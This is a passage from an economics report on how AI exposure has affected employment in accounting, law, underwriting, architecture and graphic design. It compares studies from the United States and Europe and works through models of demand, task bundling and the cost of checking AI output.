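Estimates of the fall in young workers' employment depend partly on two technical choices. About 30% of the records lack a job title, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled many of the gaps with the same worker's title from another month. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations is down 12% since November 2022 with the filled-in titles and 8% without them. The researchers also used to lead with an estimate that compared occupations within the same company, which showed a 13% decline on data to July 2025. They now lead with a simpler estimate of 19%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that estimates allowing for each company's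 overall hiring have become more sensitive to such choices.

### Unemployment and new jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic looked for displacement in the monthly government survey that the United States uses to calculate its unemployment rate. They compared the quarter of workers who had the highest observed exposure with the 30% who had none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more among the most exposed workers, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

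The study could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would easily detect a white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession, which would double the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. The exposed group is a quarter of American workers, or about 43 million people, so one point is about 430,000 of them. If all 125,600 American insurance underwriters lost their jobs and looked for new ones, the group's rate would rise by about 0.3 points, too little for the study to detect. The study can therefore rule out a collapse of office work, but it provides little evidence about any one profession.

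Unemployment figures would also not show the pattern in the payroll records, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never got a first job in accounting doesn't count as an unemployed accountant. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start a new job. The monthly rate for occupations with no exposure stayed at about 2%. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall in 2024 and ended up about half a percentage point lower. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% below its 2022 level relative to unexposed occupations. People over 25 saw no such fall.

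The 14% fall is only just statistically significant, so chance alone would produce one that large about one time in twenty. People also make mistakes when they report job changes in surveys, and some of the young people who didn't start exposed jobs may have stayed where they were, taken other work or gone back to university. The first version of the chart had its two labels swapped, which Anthropic corrected on 8 March 2026, according to TechInformed. Still, the survey is independent of ADP's records and shows a change in the same direction.

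### Interest rates and the timing of the fall

Hiring a junior employee is partly an investment. Suppose a firm borrows $50,000 to train a graduate who will earn it an extra $58,000 two years later. At an interest rate of 4%, it will owe about $54,100 and gain $3,900. At 9%, it will owe about $59,400 and lose $1,400. So when rates rise, employers tend to stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. Experienced staff also become less willing to change jobs, so fewer posts open up.

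In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that this is what happened. Both work for Google, which has an interest in concluding that AI is not to blame, but their evidence on timing is strong. In more than 238 million American job advertisements, vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, and fell for the rest of the year. The decline began months before ChatGPT came out at the end of November.

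They also note that by June 2023, almost half of the fall in employment that the Stanford study originally reported among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. OpenAI had let companies build software on ChatGPT's model only since March, and it didn't launch a version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees for businesses until August. Few large employers could have redesigned their work around a chatbot that quickly.

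A hiring freeze across all ages may explain why only young workers seem to be affected. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The next age group stays the same size because those 26-year-olds replace the workers who age out of it. Consistent with this explanation, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

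The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Using existing estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, they found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to respond less. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. But the estimates cover workers of all ages and come from rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected goods-producing industries, so they may be a poor guide to graduate hiring at consulting firms.

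When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each company's overall changes in employment, the relative decline among young workers became significant only in 2024. In their reply, they concede that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline.

The ageing argument is harder to apply to the more recent evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar split among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work at similar ages whatever their exposure. Interest rates also explain the recent data poorly. The Federal Reserve began cutting them in September 2024, yet the gap for young workers widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. Rate cuts can take time to work, and architects' billings kept falling after these ones, but the gap should not widen as the effect of high rates fades.

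Iscenko and Curto Millet have shown that AI did not start the decline, but they haven't ruled out that it contributes now, and their job advertisement data end in August 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have shown that a gap exists in a large set of companies and that interest rates alone probably can't explain it, but they haven't measured how much of it AI caused. AI probably caused little of the decline in 2022 and 2023 and a growing share since, with education, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom accounting for much of the rest.

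### Large firms in the United States and Europe

*Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, tests whether the same thing is happening in Europe. It uses online résumés and similar records from January 2021 to October 2025 for 3,907 large companies with staff in the United States and 2,150 with staff in the European Union. It groups workers by seniority instead of age, and compares more and less exposed jobs in the same company in the same month so that company-wide cuts don't distort the result.

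The number of entry-level workers fell by 8.1% in the EU and 8.6% in the United States after October 2022, but most of that fall was unrelated to exposure. Entry-level employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 3% in both regions relative to the least exposed jobs in the same company. Among junior staff, one level above, the relative fall was 4% in the EU and 5.3% in the United States. These relative falls are far below the 19% figure, partly because they leave out differences between companies and partly because they describe a different group of workers.

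Even these estimates may be too high. Bagnoli and colleagues chose their measure of exposure because it yielded the expected pattern, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. They tested three measures on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index and chose the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks, which ranked junior workers' losses most neatly by exposure. This measure gave a spread of 10.5 points between the most and least exposed groups, compared with 3.9 under the usual ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

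The similarity between the regions doesn't rule out interest rates as a cause either, since the European Central Bank also raised them steeply in 2022 and 2023. Employment one level above junior staff grew by 17.2% in the EU and 10.3% in the United States. Some of those people were presumably juniors in 2022 whose employers promoted them and didn't replace them, so promotion complicates comparisons by job level in the same way that ageing complicates comparisons by age.

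### Denmark and Norway

Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI. To find out, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including accountants and legal professionals. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

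Using a chatbot had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, including accountants and lawyers, for whom the American studies have no direct result. People who used chatbots every day showed no measurable effect either.

Chatbots were common in these workplaces. Where employers encouraged them, supplied a company version and offered training, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written. Even where employers did nothing, about 40% of workers had tried a chatbot. This suggests that Iscenko and Curto Millet understate how far AI had spread when they cite a 2025 figure of 12% of large American businesses using it to produce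 goods and services.

Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. Hiring and departures didn't differ either. If AI let firms manage with fewer juniors, the firms that adopted it should have hired fewer than other firms.

That inference can miss job losses at firms that don't use AI. Suppose one accounting practice adopts AI and wins clients from another that doesn't, and the second practice stops hiring. AI has reduced the number of jobs, but the adopter looks healthy by comparison. Firms may also cut hiring because they expect to use AI they haven't yet bought. The larger limitation is that the records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could do much unsupervised office work. The Danish result is the best available evidence that chatbots alone had displaced few people by then, but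 it doesn't measure what agents have done since.

Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used records of all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment among workers of all ages had grown by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed, which is almost no difference. Results for other countries are mixed. Bagnoli and colleagues cite a Finnish study that found no clear effect on jobs or wages in the first two years, and a British one that found cuts concentrated in junior posts, mostly through reduced hiring.

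### Occupations that BLS expected AI to affect

In November 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations that it expected AI to affect, which together had about 10 million jobs. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. If they had grown at the same rate as total employment, they would have about 100,000 more jobs.

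The result depends heavily on medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing quickly because health care is growing. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6%, the second fall in a row. Employment of graphic designers fell by 7.7% over the same year.

BLS warned that the list was not definitive. It chose the occupations because it already expected AI to affect them, and it didn't compare them with similar occupations that AI should not affect. Several were struggling for other reasons. Employment of radio announcers and disc jockeys has fallen 20.8% since May 2022, but stations were replacing live presenters with shared and recorded programmes long before then. Employment of credit clerks has fallen 26.2%, but lenders had been automating credit checks for decades.

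Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs in the year, more than any other occupation on the list. AI likely caused some of those losses, because chatbots now answer many of the same questions. But BLS collects headcounts from employers, not the reasons they changed, so its data can't separate jobs replaced by chatbots from jobs moved overseas.

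## Why similar exposure has had different effects

Lawyers and graphic designers are both in the second-highest fifth of American occupations by theoretical exposure. Yet the US legal services industry was still adding jobs in 2026, while employment of graphic designers had fallen sharply. Whether exposure leads to job losses depends on several factors that the scores don't measure, starting with how much more work clients buy when prices fall.

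### What clients do when the price falls

Suppose AI cuts the time each job takes by 30%, labour is the firm's only cost, and the firm passes the whole saving on to clients. The price then also falls by 30%. If *e* is the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%), clients buy 0.7 to the power −*e* times as many jobs. Each job takes 0.7 times as long, so employment becomes 0.7 to the power (1 − *e*) times its previous level.

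| Elasticity (*e*) | Jobs that clients buy | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 20% | Down 16% |
| 1 | Up 43% | No change |
| 1.5 | Up 71% | Up 20% |

The last row is an example of Jevons' paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, expects the same effect in two of the five professions, law and accounting, according to Angelo (2026), *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*. That would require *e* to be above 1 in both.

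His argument also depends on firms passing the savings on. If the price falls by only 15%, employment falls by 11% even when *e* is 1.5. In the earlier legal example, the lawyer's time fell from 12.6 hours to four, but the price fell only from $4,400 to a fixed $3,000. With those figures, *e* would have to be about 3 to keep the same number of lawyers busy.

Savings on underwriters' and architects' labour do little to raise demand, because that labour is a small part of what the client pays for. If an underwriter's time on the factory policy costs $600, a 30% saving takes $180 off a $44,000 premium, which would not lead a furniture maker to buy a second fire policy. If design fees are 8% of the cost of a building, the same percentage saving makes the building 2.4% cheaper, a much smaller change than interest rates cause. Even if clients then built 2.5% more, architects' employment would fall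 by 28%.

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, estimates *e* for more than 900 occupations. Richmond gave GPT-5.4 a description of each occupation and asked how much more people would buy if its output became 10% cheaper, so the estimates aren't measurements. Graphic designers were among the most elastic, on a scale from 0 to 1.8. For teachers, the model's estimates were 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers measured 0.72, so the numbers are rough at best.

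The high figure for design may well be right for designs but too high for designers' work, because the formula assumes that a professional still makes everything the client buys. With an *e* of 1.5, designers gain 20% more work, but that gain disappears if clients make a sixth of the designs themselves.

It is hard to tell from price data whether clients would buy more legal work if all of it became cheaper. Legal Evolution (2021) noted that the amount of work law firms sell seems to have little connection with their prices. In 2025, American firms raised their rates by 7.3% and still billed 2.5% more hours, according to Thomson Reuters. Clients did move work from the hundred largest firms, where rates passed $1,000 an hour, to cheaper ones, but this shows only that they compare firms on price.

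History suggests that legislation affects legal employment more than prices do. Reshef and Slattery's *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation* (2026) found that legal services' share of American employment more than doubled between 1970 and 1990 and was stable before and after. It links the rise to new areas of regulation, vaguer statutes, and laws that make a losing defendant pay the other side's lawyer. After Congress added such a rule to trademark law in 1975, filings more than doubled.

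The model still allows for AI to create work for lawyers by lowering legal costs, because people sue only if a case is worth more than it costs to bring. Suppose a tenant has a 60% chance of winning $20,000, so her claim is worth $12,000. She would not sue if her legal costs were $15,000, but she would if AI cut them to $8,000. Her landlord would then need a lawyer too. Accounting has no equivalent, since a company files one set of annual accounts whatever they cost.

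### When one task can spoil the others

Exposure scores add up a job's tasks, but Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, multiply them, following a 1993 model by Michael Kremer. Kremer named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one bad part can ruin an otherwise good product.

Suppose a lawyer divides a 40-hour week equally among reading documents, drafting, negotiating and advising. Her output is the product of the quality of her work on each task, and ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1, so her output is 1. A machine then takes over reading and drafting at a quality of 0.8, slightly worse than hers. She now has 20 hours each for negotiating and advising, which doubles their quality to 2 and raises her output to 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56. An exposure score would rate her as 50% exposed, even though she has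 become more valuable to her firm.

Automating *k* of *n* equal tasks raises output if the machine's quality exceeds the worker's old quality multiplied by ((*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*) to the power ((*n* − *k*) ÷ *k*). Imas works through the model behind this condition in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* For the lawyer the multiplier is 0.5, so even a machine only slightly more than half as good as the lawyer had been at the task would raise output.

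The weak assumption is that quality rises in proportion to time. The second hour on the phone with a client is rarely worth as much as the first. If the quality of her negotiating and advising can't rise above 1.2 however long she spends on them, her output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.92, less than before. She would then do better to take on more clients, but whether she can find them again depends on demand.

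In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. Under the demand formula, if quality does not improve, cutting the time per job by 90% leaves employment unchanged when *e* is 1 and reduces it by 68% when *e* is 0.5. So the remark holds only if clients want much more of the last 10%, or much better versions of it.

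The model also implies that automation may come suddenly. An employer who automates three of a worker's four tasks still has to pay her salary, and saves it only by automating the fourth. Imas concludes that jobs with few tasks are the most at risk, and thinks a consultant has better prospects than a truck driver. Among the five professions, a production designer who only adapts adverts to new sizes would therefore be more vulnerable than an accountant whose work also includes calling the warehouse about a rush order.

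### Where the exposed tasks are

Two jobs can have the same average exposure but very different prospects. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over nearly all of an operator's job, with software that files expense reports for economics professors, who spend the time saved on other tasks.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on American data from 2010 to 2023. The study used résumés to identify the AI applications each company had built, then matched these to its workers' tasks. Because companies that adopt AI differ in other ways from those that don't, the study relied on differences in how many AI graduates came from the universities where each company usually recruits.

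An occupation's share of a company's jobs fell by about 14.5% over five years when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher. The share rose by about 7.5% when the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset more of the losses. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, but only about 2% of their share of employment.

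That is reassuring about older AI, but generative AI probably spreads exposure more evenly across a job, which would weaken the offset. A program that reads invoices does one task, while a language model can also draft the email to the supplier and the memo to the boss.

How much AI helps also depends on the order of the tasks. Suppose AI can do three of the six steps in a job, and a person needs 20 minutes to check its work before she continues. She checks once if the three steps follow one another, but three times, for a total of an hour, if they alternate with her own. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI tends to handle steps in unbroken chains, and that jobs with scattered exposed steps use it less. In accounting, invoice capture, coding and bank matching form such a chain, whereas meetings with clients, engineers and officials separate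 an architect's exposed steps.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs whose tasks an employer can easily separate from jobs whose tasks belong together. AI takes tasks away from the first kind of job, reducing employment if demand is inelastic enough, but only helps the person who does the whole job in the second. Clients can easily buy a logo separately, for example, but American licensing boards tie architectural drawings to the architect who seals them.

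But tying tasks together can save the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task, as Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*. An architect who must control the drawings closely can direct software instead of a drafter, and a lawyer can direct it instead of a paralegal. Chubb's plan, which lists underwriting support among the areas for cuts, fits this pattern.

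### Whether the remaining work is harder or easier

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two American occupations that computers changed a great deal.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

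Accounting clerks lost simple recording tasks and kept the problem-solving, so fewer people could do the job and pay rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed knowledge, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so the occupation nearly tripled in size and pay fell by 13%. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. The worker counts come from census data, so they don't match the BLS counts for recent years.

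Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured how much expertise a task requires by the words used to describe it, on the theory that rare words tied to one field usually describe specialist work.

In a footnote, Autor and Thompson acknowledge another explanation for the decline in accounting clerks. Their model assumes an elasticity above 1. If it is lower, the number of clerks may have fallen because companies needed only so much bookkeeping. Clerks' pay has lately risen no faster than everyone else's, so weak demand probably explains the current decline better than scarce skill does, though one year of pay data isn't enough to be sure.

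The argument is useful for the professions because the same task can be routine for one person and expert for another. Drawing door schedules is among an architect's simplest tasks but among a drafter's main skills. Software that draws them would leave the architect with harder work on average and the drafter with easier work. Document review is similarly routine for lawyers and skilled work for paralegals. Lawyers' median pay did rise faster than paralegals' in the year to May 2025.

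### The cost of checking and of being wrong

The price of AI seldom explains why similar exposure has had different effects. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the companies most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending, but cautions that this doesn't show a fall in total employment. The larger costs are the time people spend checking AI's work and the mistakes they miss.

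Suppose a lawyer who charges $349 an hour can review a contract in four hours, or check an AI review in one. Using AI saves the client $1,047. But if the shorter check misses one more serious mistake in every 100 contracts than a full review would, and each mistake costs $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per contract, which leaves a saving of $47. The designer of the table advert saved 13 hours, or $780, and a 1% risk of reprinting $500 worth of leaflets has an expected cost to her client of only $5.

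The best single explanation of why design has lost work faster than law is probably that design clients can see most mistakes themselves and survive the rest. An insurer bears its own losses but can't check a price when it sets it, because mistakes show up only in later claims.

The same logic applies to AI that interprets images. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates that such AI should only assist zoologists who count wildlife, because a system that could work alone would cost too much and someone would still have to interpret the results.

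Liability keeps people in a job, but it doesn't determine how many. Richmond points out that lawyers may remain necessary while their number falls, if each handles much more work and demand hardly grows. Liability also gives senior staff a reason to keep checking work. *O-Ring Automation*, on the blog thinkingaides, describes a lead-poisoning case involving the Chicago Housing Authority in which a court punished both the lawyer who filed invented citations and the senior partner who had signed off.

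### Who pays to train beginners

A junior's routine work used to pay for most of her training. Suppose she costs a firm $70,000 a year and does routine work worth $60,000, so training her costs $10,000. If AI does the same work for $1,800, her work is worth only that much to the firm, and training her costs $68,200. Once trained, she can also leave for a competitor that paid nothing toward her training.

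This gives firms a reason to stop hiring beginners while keeping everyone else, which is the pattern in American payroll records. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that human resources executives mainly see firms using AI to merge roles and to avoid hiring where it can do many of the tasks.

Beginners may also learn faster with AI. In the labour market model of Althoff and Reichardt (2026), workers gain skill by doing tasks above their current level, and AI can simplify tasks as well as automate them. With AI's help, a junior accountant might attempt a lease calculation in her first year instead of her third. The law students who used AI for their summaries showed no loss of understanding afterwards, although one classroom exercise is limited evidence about the effects of three years of practice.

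Underwriting offers some comfort here, because insurers still managed to train enough people after software took over the easy car insurance cases.

### The five professions compared

| Profession | Would cheaper work bring more of it? | How the tasks connect | What AI takes over | Who answers for mistakes | What beginners learned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Little for audits and tax returns, perhaps more for advice | Recording steps form a chain, and errors carry into the next month | Routine recording and matching | The audit firm or tax preparer, and the company's directors | Coding and reconciling entries |
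| Law | Probably for small claims, unclear for company work | One missed clause or false citation can spoil the whole | Review, research, first drafts | The lawyer who signs or advises | Research and document review |
| Underwriting | Hardly, though faster quotes may win business | Intake and reading come before one pricing decision | Easy cases, typing, first reading | The insurer, through later claims | Basic applications |
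| Architecture | Hardly, since construction depends on interest rates | Hundreds of sheets must agree | Early pictures, some drawing and code checks | The architect who seals the drawings | Construction drawings |
| Graphic design | Yes, but clients can make their own | Small jobs separate easily | Image making and versions | Mostly the client, unless a contract says otherwise | Small, simple jobs |

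The demand argument fails most clearly for graphic designers. Job posts and employment both fell, presumably because clients started using software instead, although elastic demand should have brought designers more work.

The expertise argument also fits designers poorly. Image generators took over the expert part of the job, so there should be more designers on lower pay. Instead, American employers report fewer designers, whose pay has kept up with prices. The prediction fits freelance platforms better, where more people competed for each post. It would also fit the statistics better if they counted people like the furniture maker's owner, who did design work for an hour.

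There are more underwriters than in 2012, apparently because the harder business grew. Under the argument, software should have left a smaller group of specialists when it removed underwriters' routine decisions.

The clearest evidence of displacement outside design comes from audit firms, where heavier investment in AI was followed by fewer accounting staff, even though partners still signed every report. This is unexpected because liability should make auditors safer than underwriters, who need no licence.

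The O-ring argument suggests that accountants' remaining work should have become more valuable, but their real pay in American public accounting firms fell between 2021 and 2025, though that period began before ChatGPT's release. The training argument implies fewer openings for new lawyers, but the latest graduate employment figures still partly reflect hiring decisions made before ChatGPT, so they can't yet be used to test it.
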